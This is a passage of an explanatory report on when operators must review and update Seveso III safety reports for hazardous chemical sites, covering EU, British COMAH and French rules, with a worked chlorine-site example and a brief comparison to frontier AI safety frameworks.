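# The Seveso III safety report review: the five-year check, updates after accidents and modifications, and whether the design fits frontier AI safety plans

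## The Seveso safety report and the rules for keeping it up to date

The Seveso III Directive is the European Union's law on preventing major accidents at sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Companies that run the most hazardous of these sites must write a safety report for each one, showing that they have identified the major accidents that could happen there and taken the necessary measures. To keep the report up to date, they must review it at least every five years, and also when there is an event such as an accident or a planned change to the site.

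The Seveso rules are named after a town in northern Italy. On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at the ICMESA chemical plant in nearby Meda, which made trichlorophenol, an ingredient of weedkillers and bactericides. A cloud containing TCDD, an extremely toxic and long-lasting dioxin, spread over the surrounding area and affected Seveso in particular. According to *Seveso, 50 years on* (Magenta, 2026), thousands of people were exposed, and faster production and poor management of procedures contributed to the accident. Today's law tries to make companies think through operating changes such as faster production before they make them.

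The European Community passed its first Seveso directive in 1982 and a second in 1996. The current one, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), has applied since 1 June 2015. A directive binds governments, so each member state must write the rules into its own law, and companies' duties come from that law. (Britain has kept its own version since leaving the Union, and its review rule is regulation 10 of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, or COMAH.) A state can fail to do this properly for years. In November 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, decided to take Poland to the EU's Court of Justice over the directive, more than eleven years after the deadline for putting it into national law. According to CDE Almería's *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso* (2026), a summary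 from a documentation centre at a Spanish university, one complaint is that Polish law still does not properly include the rules on what safety reports must contain and on public access to them.

### Tiers, operators and authorities

A site's tier depends on what it holds and how much. Annex I of the European Union directive lists substances and hazard categories, most with two threshold quantities in tonnes. A site with at least 10 but less than 25 tonnes of chlorine is a lower-tier establishment, and one with 25 tonnes or more is upper-tier. The amount that counts is the largest present, or likely to be present, at any one time across the whole site.

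A site can also reach the upper tier with several substances, none of which would get it there alone. The operator divides each quantity by that substance's upper-tier threshold and adds up the fractions:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q the threshold. Fifteen tonnes of chlorine (threshold 25) and 10 tonnes of chemicals in the most acutely toxic category (threshold 20) give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the site belongs to the upper tier. The operator does the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a result of 1 or more for any of them puts the site in the upper tier. A site that crosses a threshold for less than six months is not exempt, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), a set of non-binding answers agreed by national experts and Commission staff.

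Lower-tier sites must notify the authorities of what they hold and write a major-accident prevention policy, which sets out the company's aims and who is responsible for what. Only upper-tier sites must produce a safety report. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 Seveso sites in the 27 member states in 2022. About 43% of them were in the upper tier, so roughly 4,750 sites had a safety report to maintain.

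The operator is the person or company that operates or controls the site. The competent authority is the public body, or set of bodies, that each member state appoints to examine safety reports, inspect sites and, if necessary, stop their use. Article 5 of the directive requires every operator to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and to prove to the competent authority, at any time, that it has done so. This duty to prove compliance explains a lot about the safety report. It puts the burden of proof on the operator, so an inspector does not have to show that a site is badly run.

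### What the report has to show

Article 10(1) gives the safety report five purposes. First, the operator must show that it has put its prevention policy into effect, along with a safety management system to carry it out. Second, it must show that it has identified the hazards and possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them. Third, it must show that the plant's design, construction, operation and maintenance are safe and reliable enough. Fourth, it must show that it has drawn up an internal emergency plan, and give the public authorities the information they need for their own plan outside the site. Fifth, the report must tell the authority enough to decide what anyone may build near the site, so an outdated report can mislead town planners as well as the plant's own staff.

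Annex II sets the minimum contents of the report, which include a description of the site and its surroundings, an inventory with the maximum quantity of each dangerous substance, the accident scenarios, maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas an accident could reach, and a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes. For each scenario, the operator gives either a probability or the conditions under which it would occur. The Seveso Expert Group regards this choice as a deliberate compromise between national traditions, so a report from one country may contain many numbers and one from another almost none.

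Much of a safety report can go out of date even if the operator changes nothing at the site. A neighbour may build a warehouse, pipes may corrode, or people may learn from an explosion at a plant on another continent that a familiar process is more dangerous than they thought.

### When the operator must look again

The review rules all distinguish between reviewing the safety report to check whether it still holds and updating it when the review finds that it no longer does. Article 10(5) of the European Union directive uses the phrase "review and where necessary update", so a review can lawfully end with no change.

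Article 10 requires the operator to send the authority an updated report, or the updated parts, without delay, but does not require it to send anything after a review that changed nothing. Unless national law adds such a duty, the authority would learn of that review only by asking, which it can do because Article 5 entitles it to proof at any time. The operator may have no record of the review to show, however. Annex III calls for a documented review by senior management of the prevention policy and the management system, but it does not mention the safety report.

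**The five-year review.** The operator must review the safety report at least every five years, regardless of what has happened on site. This is the only review rule that doesn't depend on someone first noticing a reason for a review. It can pick up corrosion, new housing nearby, and a series of alterations that were each too minor to trigger a review.

The operator must also review the report after a major accident at its own site. Under Article 3, a major emission, fire or explosion counts as a major accident if it results from uncontrolled developments, involves a dangerous substance and leads to serious danger to health or the environment, immediate or delayed. The definition depends more on danger than on damage, so a large toxic release that the wind carries out to sea could qualify without hurting anyone.

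Such accidents are rare. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025), a short news summary, gives an average of under 22 major accidents a year for 2019 to 2022. The full report lists 87 events over those four years, which matches that average, but 25 of them were near misses or other events. The 62 that met the criteria for a major accident make 15 or 16 a year. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because cases still under investigation are missing. Even if all 62 had happened at upper-tier sites, that would be about one a year for every 300 such sites. Most safety reports will go through repeated five-year reviews without an accident ever prompting a review, so the other rules have to prompt nearly all updates.

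**New facts or new knowledge.** The operator must also review the report at any other time when new facts or new technical knowledge about safety justify it. This includes lessons from accidents, including those at other operators' plants, and "as far as possible" from near misses, as well as better methods of assessing hazards. The rule sets no date and doesn't list which facts qualify, so someone has to judge whether the new information is important enough. Operators may be reluctant to make that judgement, which is presumably why the authority can also request a review.

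A separate rule, in Article 11, covers planned changes to the site, an installation, a storage facility or a process, and to the nature, physical form or quantity of the dangerous substances. It applies when a change "could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards" or could move the site from one tier to the other. The word "could" sets a fairly low bar, because the operator only has to see that the hazard might grow. Before making such a change, the operator must review the notification, the prevention policy, the safety management system and the safety report, update whichever of them need it, and send the authority the details of those updates.

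Operators choose and schedule modifications, so they can review the risks beforehand, whereas a review prompted by an accident can only follow it and use the information it brings. Safety engineers call the advance review management of change, and Annex III requires it as part of the safety management system. JRC (2017), a bulletin from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines it as a process of review and authorisation "prior to implementation", meant to ensure that a change brings in no unforeseen hazard and does not raise an existing risk without anyone knowing. If the operator updates the safety report only after filling a new tank, the neighbours are already exposed to the risk that the update describes.

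However, Article 11 requires the operator only to inform the authority "in advance" of a modification, not to wait for an answer. Article 10(6) requires the authority to give its conclusions on safety reports for new sites, first reports and reviews under Article 10(5), but it does not mention updates under Article 11. On the text alone, an operator could send in its update and start work the next day. Member states can close the gap with a permit system, and Article 13 already requires them to control such modifications through their land-use policies. The rule is stricter for a site that moves up from the lower tier, which counts as a new upper-tier establishment and must send the authority a complete safety report a reasonable time beforehand.

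### What the authority does, and two shorter clocks

Once a report arrives, the authority must examine it and send the operator its conclusions "within a reasonable period", which the directive does not define in weeks or months. After each inspection, by contrast, the authority has four months to send the operator its conclusions and the list of necessary actions.

Article 19 backs these conclusions with the power to stop a site. Member states must prohibit the use of a site, or part of one, if the operator's measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are seriously deficient. They may prohibit it if the operator has failed to submit a notification, report or other required information on time. The Seveso Expert Group explains that "may" leaves authorities a range of responses to lateness while keeping prohibition for blatant disregard. Operators can appeal. Authorities seldom use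 prohibition. Nine member states reported using it for serious deficiencies between 2019 and 2022, at 67 sites in total.

Article 20 also requires inspections, whether or not the authority has received a report. Visits to an upper-tier site must be no more than a year apart, and visits to a lower-tier site no more than three years apart, unless the authority has drawn up a programme based on a systematic appraisal of each site's hazards. Inspectors must check that the safety report adequately reflects conditions at the site. Annual visits therefore partly make up for the long gap between five-year reviews, because an inspector who finds a tank missing from the report has probably found a change that should have led to a review. The authority must also carry out extra inspections as soon as possible after serious accidents, near misses and complaints.

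Emergency plans must be reviewed more often than the safety report. Article 12(6) requires operators (for the plan inside the site) and public authorities (for the plan outside it) to review and test the plans at least every three years, and to update them where necessary. The directive doesn't explain why the interval is three years for plans and five for the report. A likely reason is that emergency plans depend on fire crews, control rooms and people's names and roles, which change faster than the plant's equipment. Article 12(6) also requires reviews to consider changes within the emergency services.

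| Duty | Who acts | When | Article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-year review of the safety report | Operator | At least every five years | 10(5) |
| Review after a major accident on site | Operator | Afterwards, with no fixed deadline | 10(5) |
| Review for new facts or knowledge | Operator, on its own initiative or at the authority's request | When the new information justifies it | 10(5) |
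| Review for a significant modification | Operator | Before the modification | 11 |
| Conclusions on the report | Authority | Within a reasonable period of receiving it | 10(6) |
| Review and test of emergency plans | Operator and public authorities | At least every three years | 12(6) |
| Visit to an upper-tier site | Authority | At least yearly, unless a hazard-based programme sets another interval | 20(4) |

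### An example: more chlorine in year two, an accident in year four

Suppose a site keeps up to 30 tonnes of chlorine, which puts it in the upper tier. In year zero, it has just opened and the authority has examined its safety report. Unless something requires an earlier review, the operator must review the report by year five.

In year two the operator wants a second tank, which would raise the stock by 50% to 45 tonnes. Article 7(4) already requires it to tell the authority in advance about any significant increase in quantity, and this one is clearly significant. The Seveso Expert Group suggests that 10% may be a reasonable cut-off in many cases, but that it should be lower where the stock is very large, because 10% could then exceed 5% of the upper-tier threshold. Member states must report an accident to the Commission if it releases at least that 5%. For chlorine, 5% of the threshold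 is 1.25 tonnes, while 10% of this site's stock is 3 tonnes. Any site that is in the upper tier because of one substance has the same problem, since it holds at least the full threshold and a tenth of its stock is therefore at least twice the 5%. The 10% cut-off is therefore too high for the many sites that must write safety reports because of a single chemical.

Article 11 sets a separate test, whether the change could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards. A second tank of toxic gas plainly could, so the operator must review its release scenarios, its maps of the affected area and its protective equipment, update what needs updating, and give the authority the details before the modification. Even if it concludes that the two tanks cannot fail together and that the worst release is no bigger than before, it must still update the report, because the inventory lists the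 maximum quantity on site and that figure will change. An operator that filled the tank first and updated the report in year three would break the rule, however good the update was.

(Had the site been going from 20 tonnes to 35, it would have crossed from the lower tier to the upper. It would then have needed its first safety report, not an update to an old one.)

In year three the emergency plans are due for review and testing, assuming the last test was in year zero. The yearly visits continue throughout.

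In year four a loading hose splits and two tonnes of chlorine escape, putting people outside the site in serious danger. The operator puts its emergency plan into effect and informs the authority as soon as practicable of the circumstances, the substance, the data on effects, and the steps it plans to take to prevent a repeat. The authority inspects and investigates. Because two tonnes is above the 1.25-tonne threshold, the member state has to report the accident to the Commission within a year. The operator must also review its safety report under Article 10(5). The directive sets no deadline for finishing that review. This is awkward because investigation findings tend to arrive in pieces, so the operator may need to go back to the report more than once.

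If a worker had closed the valve after a few kilograms had escaped, the incident would have been a near miss and the accident rule would not have applied. A review would then have depended on the operator or the authority deciding that the incident had taught them something that justified one, even though the lesson about the hose would have been much the same.

Article 10(5) does not settle whether the review after the accident restarts the five-year clock. If the operator reviewed the entire report in year four, it has a fair argument that the next five-year review is due in year nine. If it reviewed only chlorine loading, nobody has checked chapters such as the one on the solvent store since year zero, and the five-year review is due in year five. The cautious course is to do the full review in year five, unless national rules give a clear answer.

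### Safety frameworks for frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, write safety frameworks that serve some of the same purposes as a safety report. A framework sets out which severe risks the company tests its models for, which test results will lead it to act, and what it will then do. One common risk is that a model could give someone with little training real help in making a biological weapon, and a common response is to add safeguards or hold the model back until they are ready. In both cases, the company that creates the hazard writes the document, and what the document describes keeps changing. A new model, further training of an old one or access to new tools can each put an earlier assessment out of date. The developer knows about these changes in advance, much as the chlorine operator knows about its second tank, but it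 may learn that a safeguard does not work only after somebody has got past it. Review rules for a framework therefore have to settle the same two questions as the directive, which are how long the document may stand when nothing seems to have happened and which changes are big enough to require a review before they are made. Five years is probably too long for a framework, since a chemical plant can run for years on the same equipment, while an AI company may release several models in one year.

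## The British approach: review on each change, with the five-year check as a backstop

The directive requires both five-year reviews and event-based reviews, but it does not specify how much to rely on each. British regulators want operators to review the safety report whenever something important changes, so that little is left to discover at the five-year review. British law supports this approach fairly well, but it is much less clear that operators follow it.

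### What regulation 10 requires

Regulation 10 of COMAH 2015, headed *Review of safety reports*, applies in England, Wales and Scotland. An operator must review its safety report within five years of the date on which it last sent the report to the competent authority. If it did not have to send the report, for instance because a review had ended without any revision, the five years run from its last review. (Under a transitional rule, some reports from before 2015 take their starting date from the old regulations.)

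Five events also require a review, however recent the last one was.

| Event | When the operator reviews the report | When it sends any revised parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A major accident at the site | Afterwards | Without delay |
| New facts or technical knowledge about safety, including lessons from accidents and near misses | When they justify a review | Without delay |
| New knowledge about how to assess hazards | When it justifies a review | Without delay |
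| A modification that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards | Before making it | Before making it |
| A change to the safety management system that could have significant consequences for preventing or limiting major accidents | Afterwards | Without delay |

Most of this comes from the directive, but the British rule on safety management systems goes further. It covers organisational changes that could affect major accidents, such as handing maintenance to a contractor or merging two supervisors' jobs, even if the plant stays the same. The directive's rule on modifications does not clearly cover these. However, the operator only has to review the report after such a change, whereas it must do so before changing the plant. It is hard to see a safety reason for the difference, since companies plan reorganisations in advance, just as they plan new tanks, and cutting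 the night shift could make a site more dangerous from the first night.

Britain also closes the directive's gap on reviews that lead to no revision. Under regulation 10(6), an operator that reviews its report without revising it must tell the authority in writing, without delay. The authority should therefore have a date for every review, and it can question an operator that has sent nothing for years.

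The official advice to operators on notifying the authority is narrower than the law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes up the competent authority at most sites together with an environment agency. Its web summary, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, mentions a notice only where the five-year review leads to no revision. Regulation 10(6) also covers change reviews. An operator that relied on the summary could carry out a change review, decide that the report still held, and not tell the authority.

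Before making a modification, the operator must send the revised parts of the safety report. Regulation 10 sets no minimum notice period and does not make the operator wait for a reply, so it leaves the same gap as Article 11 of the directive.

### The reasoning behind the backstop

The fullest explanation of the British arrangement is Beals (2004), *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8*, a conference paper for chemical engineers by a principal inspector at HSE. It covers regulation 8 of the 1999 COMAH regulations, the predecessor of today's regulation 10. Regulation 8 had the same five-year limit and also called for a review when there were new facts or technical knowledge, changes to the safety management system, or modifications. It did not list major accidents separately, although an accident at an operator's own site would almost certainly have counted as a new fact.

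He starts from the premise that operators can rarely keep a plant as they built it, but the law does not require them to maintain the safety report continuously, so they need to know when to look at it again. In his account, change reviews should pick up every significant issue when it arises. The five-year review is a "back-stop" for the minor changes in between, which were too small to justify a review individually but may matter once they have added up.

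Stoker (2009), in *COMAH*, an article for a health and safety magazine, gives the example of a large storage terminal that had submitted its safety report two years earlier and had bought almost no new equipment since. A valve on the pipe feeding a tank failed, and the company fitted a similar one. The original closed if it lost its compressed air supply, but the new one opened. At about the same time, an experienced employee retired and a new maintenance contractor took over. Perhaps nobody left on the site knew that the valve was part of the system that stopped the tank from overfilling, and the contractor might fit the same type to other tanks. After these small changes, the safety report would still include protection that the site was gradually losing.

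No single step here looks like a significant modification. A five-year review could find the problem, but only if somebody compares the report's claims with the installed valves. A reviewer who worked from the modification log would find a routine replacement, or no entry for the valve at all.

Where operators had done their change reviews properly, Beals expected the five-year review to be "light-touch" and to bring the authority little new information. It only had to confirm that the report still served its purposes and contained what the law required. The authority can also use the five-year review to check how well the system works, because if a revision contains a lot of new information, the operator probably missed some change reviews. Beals suggested that operators send with their five-year review a description of the changes since the last full review that they had thought too small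 for a change review. An inspector can then question decisions not to review, which would otherwise leave little trace.

The operator may also carry out a full review early, which restarts the five-year clock. Beals explains that a change review counts as a full one if it covers the whole report. This settles the question the directive left open for the chlorine site, whose next deadline would move only if the operator reviewed the entire report after the accident. Beals was writing about the old regulation. The current one counts from the date the operator last sent the report and doesn't specify whether sending a few revised pages is enough. His test still seems the sensible reading, because otherwise an operator could indefinitely put off reviewing its solvent store by sending in new pages about chlorine.

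Restarting the five-year clock also gives operators a reason to do more than the minimum. A company whose engineers and risk assessors are already working on a large modification can extend the review to the rest of the site and push back its next deadline.

### What the regulator found

By 2004 the authority had been receiving safety reports under the 1999 regulations for about four years, and it had expected operators to revise them as sites changed. Beals reports that it received far fewer revisions than expected, and that most came before modifications to installations or processes. Very few operators seem to have revised a report because they had learned something new or reorganised their management. Beals gives no figures, so the size of the shortfall is unclear.

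Many operators also mistakenly thought they had to resubmit the whole report every five years, when the law required them to review it and revise it where necessary. This misunderstanding probably made the shortage of revisions worse, because a company that expects to rewrite its whole report in year five has little reason to correct a chapter in year two.

Many reviews were also about to fall due at the same time. Under the transitional rules of the 1999 regulations, the first group of sites had until 3 February 2000 to submit their reports, so their first five-year reviews were due together in February 2005. A larger group was due a year later. Beals worried that operators and inspectors would spend too much effort on this first cycle, particularly if operators sent in unnecessary complete new reports. If every site reviews its report on the last permitted day, the sites that were due together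 in 2005 are due together again in 2010 and 2015. Early full reviews spread out the deadlines, because each one restarts the five-year period for a single site on a different date.

He offers several explanations for the missing revisions. Operators had been busy writing their first reports and getting them through assessment, which in some cases took longer than expected. They may also not have known where the thresholds lay. The law required a review when a change to the plant or the management system could have "significant repercussions", but the guidance had not made clear what that meant. On management changes, the guidance concentrated on those that affected a whole site, although management changes happen at many levels. The rule on new facts had no threshold, so read literally, it would have required a review after almost any news about safety.

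The authority had also found that few reports were truly part of how companies managed safety. Operators often saw the report mainly as a legal hurdle. This explanation is the most worrying. Operators will eventually finish their first submissions, and HSE can write clearer guidance, but neither would make a company use a document it regards as paperwork.

Beals thought operators were probably still reviewing their underlying risk assessments but not putting the results in the safety report. If he was right, the plants may have been no less safe, and the main loss was to the authority, which uses the reports to plan inspections and advise on building near the sites. Otherwise, companies were changing plants without thinking about major accidents. The number of revisions could not show which was true. Operators had to report a review that led to no changes only if it was the five-year review,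 so the authority could not tell a site that had reviewed its report and found it sound from one that had not reviewed it.

His evidence comes from the first cycle, when operators were new to the regulations, so it only weakly supports claims about how they behave now.

### The remedies, and the living safety report

The authority planned to put most of its effort into guidance and inspection. Beals promised guidance by the autumn of 2004 to help operators judge when a change calls for a review and how much of the report it should cover. He wanted operators to consider what each change meant for the whole report before picking out the parts that needed closer attention. Inspectors would look at companies' procedures for managing change, including how they decided whether a review was necessary. The authority would also pass on news of accidents, new laws and new technical standards, so that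 operators did not have to find all of it themselves.

He also wanted revisions to take less work to handle. An operator would explain what prompted the review, how it decided a review was necessary, how it carried out the review and why it reached its conclusions. If the operator incorporated the changes into the full report, it would add a short note showing where they were, so that assessors did not have to reread everything. The authority would first read each revision quickly to decide how much attention it needed, and would do as much of the checking as possible on site.

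HSE also proposed reordering regulation 8 so that readers would see the five-year review as a backstop, requiring operators to give their notices in writing, and recording on a public register when a five-year review had led to no revision. Regulation 10 now requires written notice, and does so for change reviews as well. But the five-year rule still comes first, followed by the list of events, which opens with the words "Despite paragraph (1)". The order doesn't change anyone's duties, but a manager who reads the regulation quickly sees the deadline before the events and may not realise that the five-year review is meant as a backstop.

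For the longer term, Beals favoured the "living safety report", which the operator revises at the time of each change. The term had become common after Lord Cullen's inquiries into rail safety, which followed the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. But he warned that continuous revision could become too bureaucratic, with no proportionate benefit to health, safety or the environment. Writing and assessing each revision takes time from other safety work. To guard against this, he proposed shorter reports. If the authority and industry agreed on what a report has to demonstrate, operators could leave out everything else, and their reports would go out of date less often.

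He recommended a much smaller first step than constantly revising the report. Companies already assess the risks of a change before they approve it, and he wanted them to decide at that point whether the safety report also needs a review. At the chlorine site, the engineer proposing a second tank would have to answer that question before anyone signed off the work. For most changes the answer would be a quick "no", and a few would lead to a review and perhaps a revision. Because operators would rewrite the report only occasionally, they would avoid most of the paperwork he feared.

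### The procedure now

The main official guide to the regulations, known by its series code L111, is now in its third edition, HSE's *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) 2015* (2015). An article by a consultancy, SLR's *COMAH safety reports* (2024), reproduces its examples of changes that may have significant consequences. Some are obvious, such as a new substance, a new process or a larger quantity. Others are easier to overlook:

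- receiving a substance by ship once a week instead of by road tanker every day
- keeping equipment in service beyond its design life
- changing the number of people who work in a control room or another occupied building
- switching from liquid to gaseous chlorine

These examples help with the problem of unclear thresholds because they show a manager which kinds of change to check. But they don't include quantities. The list includes a change in the amount of a dangerous substance, for example, but the operator still has to decide how big a change counts.

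By 2009 the authority had also given a general test, which Stoker quotes. A change has significant repercussions if it alters the nature of the major-accident risks, so that the operator needs different measures to keep them "as low as reasonably practicable". (Under that standard, a company must keep reducing a risk until further measures would take money, time and trouble far out of proportion to the reduction.) The test is reasonable, but an operator can apply it only after working out how the change affects the risks, which is a good part of the review itself. That is another reason to include the question in the risk assessment that companies carry out for every change.

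The authority's assessors use the Safety Report Assessment Manual, which sets out how to handle the reports and revisions that operators submit. HSE introduced a new version on 1 July 2006, according to its *Safety report assessment guidance (Technical aspects)*. By then, both groups of reviews that had worried Beals had fallen due. The version for the 2015 regulations has separate criteria for the description of the site, the prediction of accidents, the management system, several branches of engineering, human factors, the environment and emergency response. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* describes this version as an update to procedures and explains that assessors still look for the same content.

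The directive requires only that conclusions come within a reasonable period, but the British authority has given operators more definite times. According to HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide to what operators can expect, the local inspector arranges a meeting, normally at least six months before a five-year revision arrives, to discuss the likely changes and anything outstanding from the last assessment and from inspections. The authority gives its conclusions within four months of receiving the revised report, or within six if the changes are more significant. The first inspection follows within six to nine months of the assessment.

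If an operator must send its revised report by 1 June 2030, the meeting should take place by 1 December 2029, and the conclusions should arrive by 1 October 2030, or by 1 December if a lot has changed. The inspection that follows could be as late as September 2031, 15 months after the operator sends the report. Other inspections may happen in the meantime, but if an operator saves up its changes for the five-year revision, the authority may not read about a change made in year one until year five, and may not check it on site until year six.

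HSE prefers to keep office-based assessment short and spend the time on site, checking whether the report matches what happens there. Focus on Enforcement's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (2013), a government review of how the regulators were treating chemical companies, reported that industry welcomed the shift. Some companies still found the safety report onerous and asked whether a shorter exercise could achieve most of the benefit. One complained that it took time away from other safety work, and feared that the report could become an end in itself. These companies would save money if the rules were lighter, but their complaints match the risk that Beals had described from the regulator's side nine years earlier.

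The authority also charges operators for the hours it works, including those spent assessing safety reports. Focus on Enforcement put the average charge for all COMAH work at £17,500 per company in the chemicals sector in 2011/12. Some companies reported that the charges discouraged them from asking for advice, and the charges could also discourage them from sending in revisions. Stoker tells operators that the less they change and resubmit, the quicker and cheaper the review will be. That is good advice for a company whose report is still accurate, but a company unsure whether its report needs revising has a financial reason to decide that it doesn't.

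### Whether operators still wait for the deadline

Two trade articles, Stoker (2009) and SLR (2024), claim that most companies leave the report alone until the five-year deadline approaches. They are probably not independent observations, because their wording is almost the same and the later article seems to have reused the earlier text. Stoker worked for HFL Risk Services, and SLR (2019) announced that it had bought HFL Consulting, a process-safety firm based in Manchester. Neither article offers any data. Both recommend a review every year or two, and both come from firms that sell help with safety reports, so the firms have an interest in persuading operators to review more often.

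Other consultants describe related problems. In *COMAaaaargH! COMAH Reports Gone Wrong*, McGregor, Beedle and colleagues draw on the experience of the engineering company ABB. They list failure to capture changes since the last submission among the common reasons for the authority to challenge a report. Operators can find it hard to keep track of changes on their own site, and harder to learn what a neighbour has done, especially if the neighbour falls outside COMAH and has never had to study its own hazards in the same depth. Companies sometimes also delay or never finish the five-yearly updates of the hazard studies on which the report depends. McGregor and colleagues add that companies fail to use their reports to the full "all too often", but they too give no numbers.

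Official statistics do not show how many operators reviewed their safety reports on time, or how many revised them between five-year reviews. The *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) Performance Report 2016/17*, from the COMAH Strategic Forum, a joint body of regulators and industry, covers the 884 COMAH sites that existed in March 2017. It includes inspection ratings on subjects such as ageing plant and emergency preparedness, and a count of 1,236 actions that the regulator required of sites that year, but no figures on safety report reviews or revisions.

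HSE must carry out a five-year review of the 2015 regulations themselves to examine whether they have met their objectives. For this review, it asked operators and emergency planners to fill in an anonymous survey, HSE's *COMAH 2015 post-implementation review (PIR)*, by the end of July 2019. A survey like this can collect opinions about the rules, but it is a poor way to find out whether companies review their reports late, even though HSE promised not to use the answers for inspections.

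The authority's own files would be a better source. Under regulation 10, every review should end in either a revision or a written notice, and the authority receives both on a known date. If most of them arrive in the last few months before a site's deadline, operators are relying on the five-year review where HSE wanted them to review on each change.

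## France, Italy and Germany: set questions every five years and fixed tests for a significant change

Since February 2017, operators of upper-tier sites in France have had to go through 11 set points at each five-year review and write up the results in a separate document, the review notice (*notice de réexamen*). British law leaves operators to decide what to examine. Germany and Italy have put more detail into the test for whether a planned change is significant.

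### The 11 points

France had 1,365 Seveso sites in 2020, 725 of them upper-tier, according to Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée's *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments* (2022), a conference paper from Ineris, the French public institute for industrial risk. Reviewing each upper-tier site every five years means about 145 reviews a year.

Until 2017 French operators had to revise the whole report at each five-year review. The Ministère de l'Environnement changed this with its *Avis du 8 février 2017 relatif au réexamen quinquennal* (2017). Under the notice, operators use the review to check that the site is still compatible with its surroundings and to find possible improvements in how they control its risks. The ministry added that it did not want operators to rebuild existing reports from scratch.

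| What the operator looks at | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Developments elsewhere | 1. Professional standards of good practice<br>2. Newly available safety technology<br>3. Scientific and technical advances on the substances and on dangerous phenomena such as explosions<br>4. New regulations, and official orders for the site |
| The site's own record | 5. Shortcomings that inspectors or internal checks found, and whether the remedies worked<br>6. Results of the programme for checking ageing equipment<br>7. Modifications since the last revision that affect the report's accident scenarios<br>8. Failures of safety measures, and lessons from accidents and near misses at the site, in the company and in the sector<br>9. Lessons from emergency exercises |
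| The surroundings | 10. Changes nearby, such as new housing or a new plant whose accidents could spread to the site |
| The risk analysis | 11. The risk analysis, in the light of the other ten points |

Tillier and colleagues consider points 2 and 7 the most important. Point 7 exists because French operators need a new safety report for a major modification but only have to inform the authority of a minor one, and a site can make many minor ones in five years. The ministry wants operators to decide whether the combined effect of these minor modifications calls the risk analysis into question. Beals gave the British five-year review the same purpose, but French operators have to show how they reached their conclusion.

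For point 8, operators compare how often each safety measure failed with how often it was called on, in tests or in real use. French reports rely on probabilities, so operators can compare the observed failure rate directly with the assumed one. If a report assumes that a shut-off valve fails once in every 100 uses, but the valve failed three of its 40 tests in the last five years, the assumed rate is almost certainly too low. Operators also have to check whether similar plants elsewhere have had kinds of accident that their own report does not include.

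Point 10 matters so much in France because of an explosion at the AZF plant in Toulouse in 2001, which killed 31 people, injured more than 3,000 and caused about €3 billion of damage. Until then, French safety reports were based on the worst case. A law of July 2003 introduced probabilities, along with plans to control building near upper-tier sites. Operators now place each possible accident on an official grid, according to how likely it is and how many people it could affect. Some squares are acceptable, some are unacceptable, and for those in between the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a developer builds flats within reach of a toxic cloud, the number of people affected rises, so an accident can move into the unacceptable part of the grid even though the plant hasn't changed.

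French operators also have some guidance on how much new knowledge should prompt a revision, a question that troubled Beals. The Ministère de l'Environnement looks for a notable advance in knowledge, such as documented findings about a substance's toxicity or the discovery that existing models badly underestimate an effect. The advance must also significantly change the hazard, in particular the distances the effects would reach. An improved version of the modelling software is not necessarily enough. Operators still have to judge what is "notable", but they can at least rule out most software updates.

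### Three questions, and what one "no" leads to

After the 11 points, the operator answers three questions:

1. Are the safety measures still good enough, without any new ones?
2. Are the conclusions of the safety report still valid?
3. Is the site still compatible with its surroundings?

If all three answers are yes, the operator leaves the report as it is or makes a light update, for instance to add minor modifications and correct the diagrams. If any answer is no, the operator must revise the report, completely or only for the installations concerned.

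For the first question, the ministry expects operators to judge whether their existing measures are sufficient, effective, reliable and durable, and whether they could add new ones at a cost that is not disproportionate to the benefit. On a plain reading, an operator whose plant has not changed might have to answer no because a much better gas detector has come on the market.

Suppose a town has opened a school within reach of a chlorine release. The operator has to answer no to the third question and revise the chlorine part of its report, but it can leave the part on its solvent store unchanged. It also has to decide whether further safety measures are possible and, where appropriate, give a timetable for them. It sends the revised report and the review notice to the prefect, who represents the national government in the area. The operator must keep the old names and numbers for the accidents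 and explain any changed assumptions, so that inspectors can compare the two versions.

The inspectors then examine the revised report. *Les évolutions réglementaires Post-Lubrizol* (2020), from the ministry's risk-prevention directorate (DGPR), sets out the prefect's three options under rules from 2020. The prefect can tell the operator that the site's legal requirements need no change. If unacceptable dangers remain, the prefect can impose new requirements. If no further measure would remove the dangers, the prefect reports to the minister, who can consider closing the activity down.

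Operators that answer yes to all three questions must still send in the notice, which inspectors analyse. If the inspectors accept its conclusion, they do not also need to examine the updated report, according to *Le réexamen quinquennal des études de dangers des établissements Seveso seuil haut*, an information sheet from DREAL Centre-Val de Loire, a regional environment office. In Britain, an operator that has reviewed its report without revising it only has to tell the authority so in writing. The French authority also receives the operator's reasons on each point and can dispute them.

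Operators have a motive to answer yes, because a "no" means writing two documents instead of one and may end with the authority adding new requirements for the site. The main protection is that the authority can order a revision at any time, including when it disagrees with the notice.

The ministry has also specified that the five years run from the last version of the report, from the last revision or update that followed a five-year review or, if the review changed nothing, from the date the prefect received the notice. If a large site has split its report into parts written at different times, the five-year limit applies to each part separately, so revising one part does not postpone the review of another.

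### What the Lubrizol fire added

On 26 September 2019 a fire burned more than three hectares at the Lubrizol chemical plant and the neighbouring Normandie Logistique site in Rouen. According to DGPR, the fire did not match the scenarios in the emergency plan, so there was too little firefighting foam, and the outdoor storage area had too few detectors. DGPR also reports that crisis managers had trouble finding out what was stored there and which pollutants the smoke might contain.

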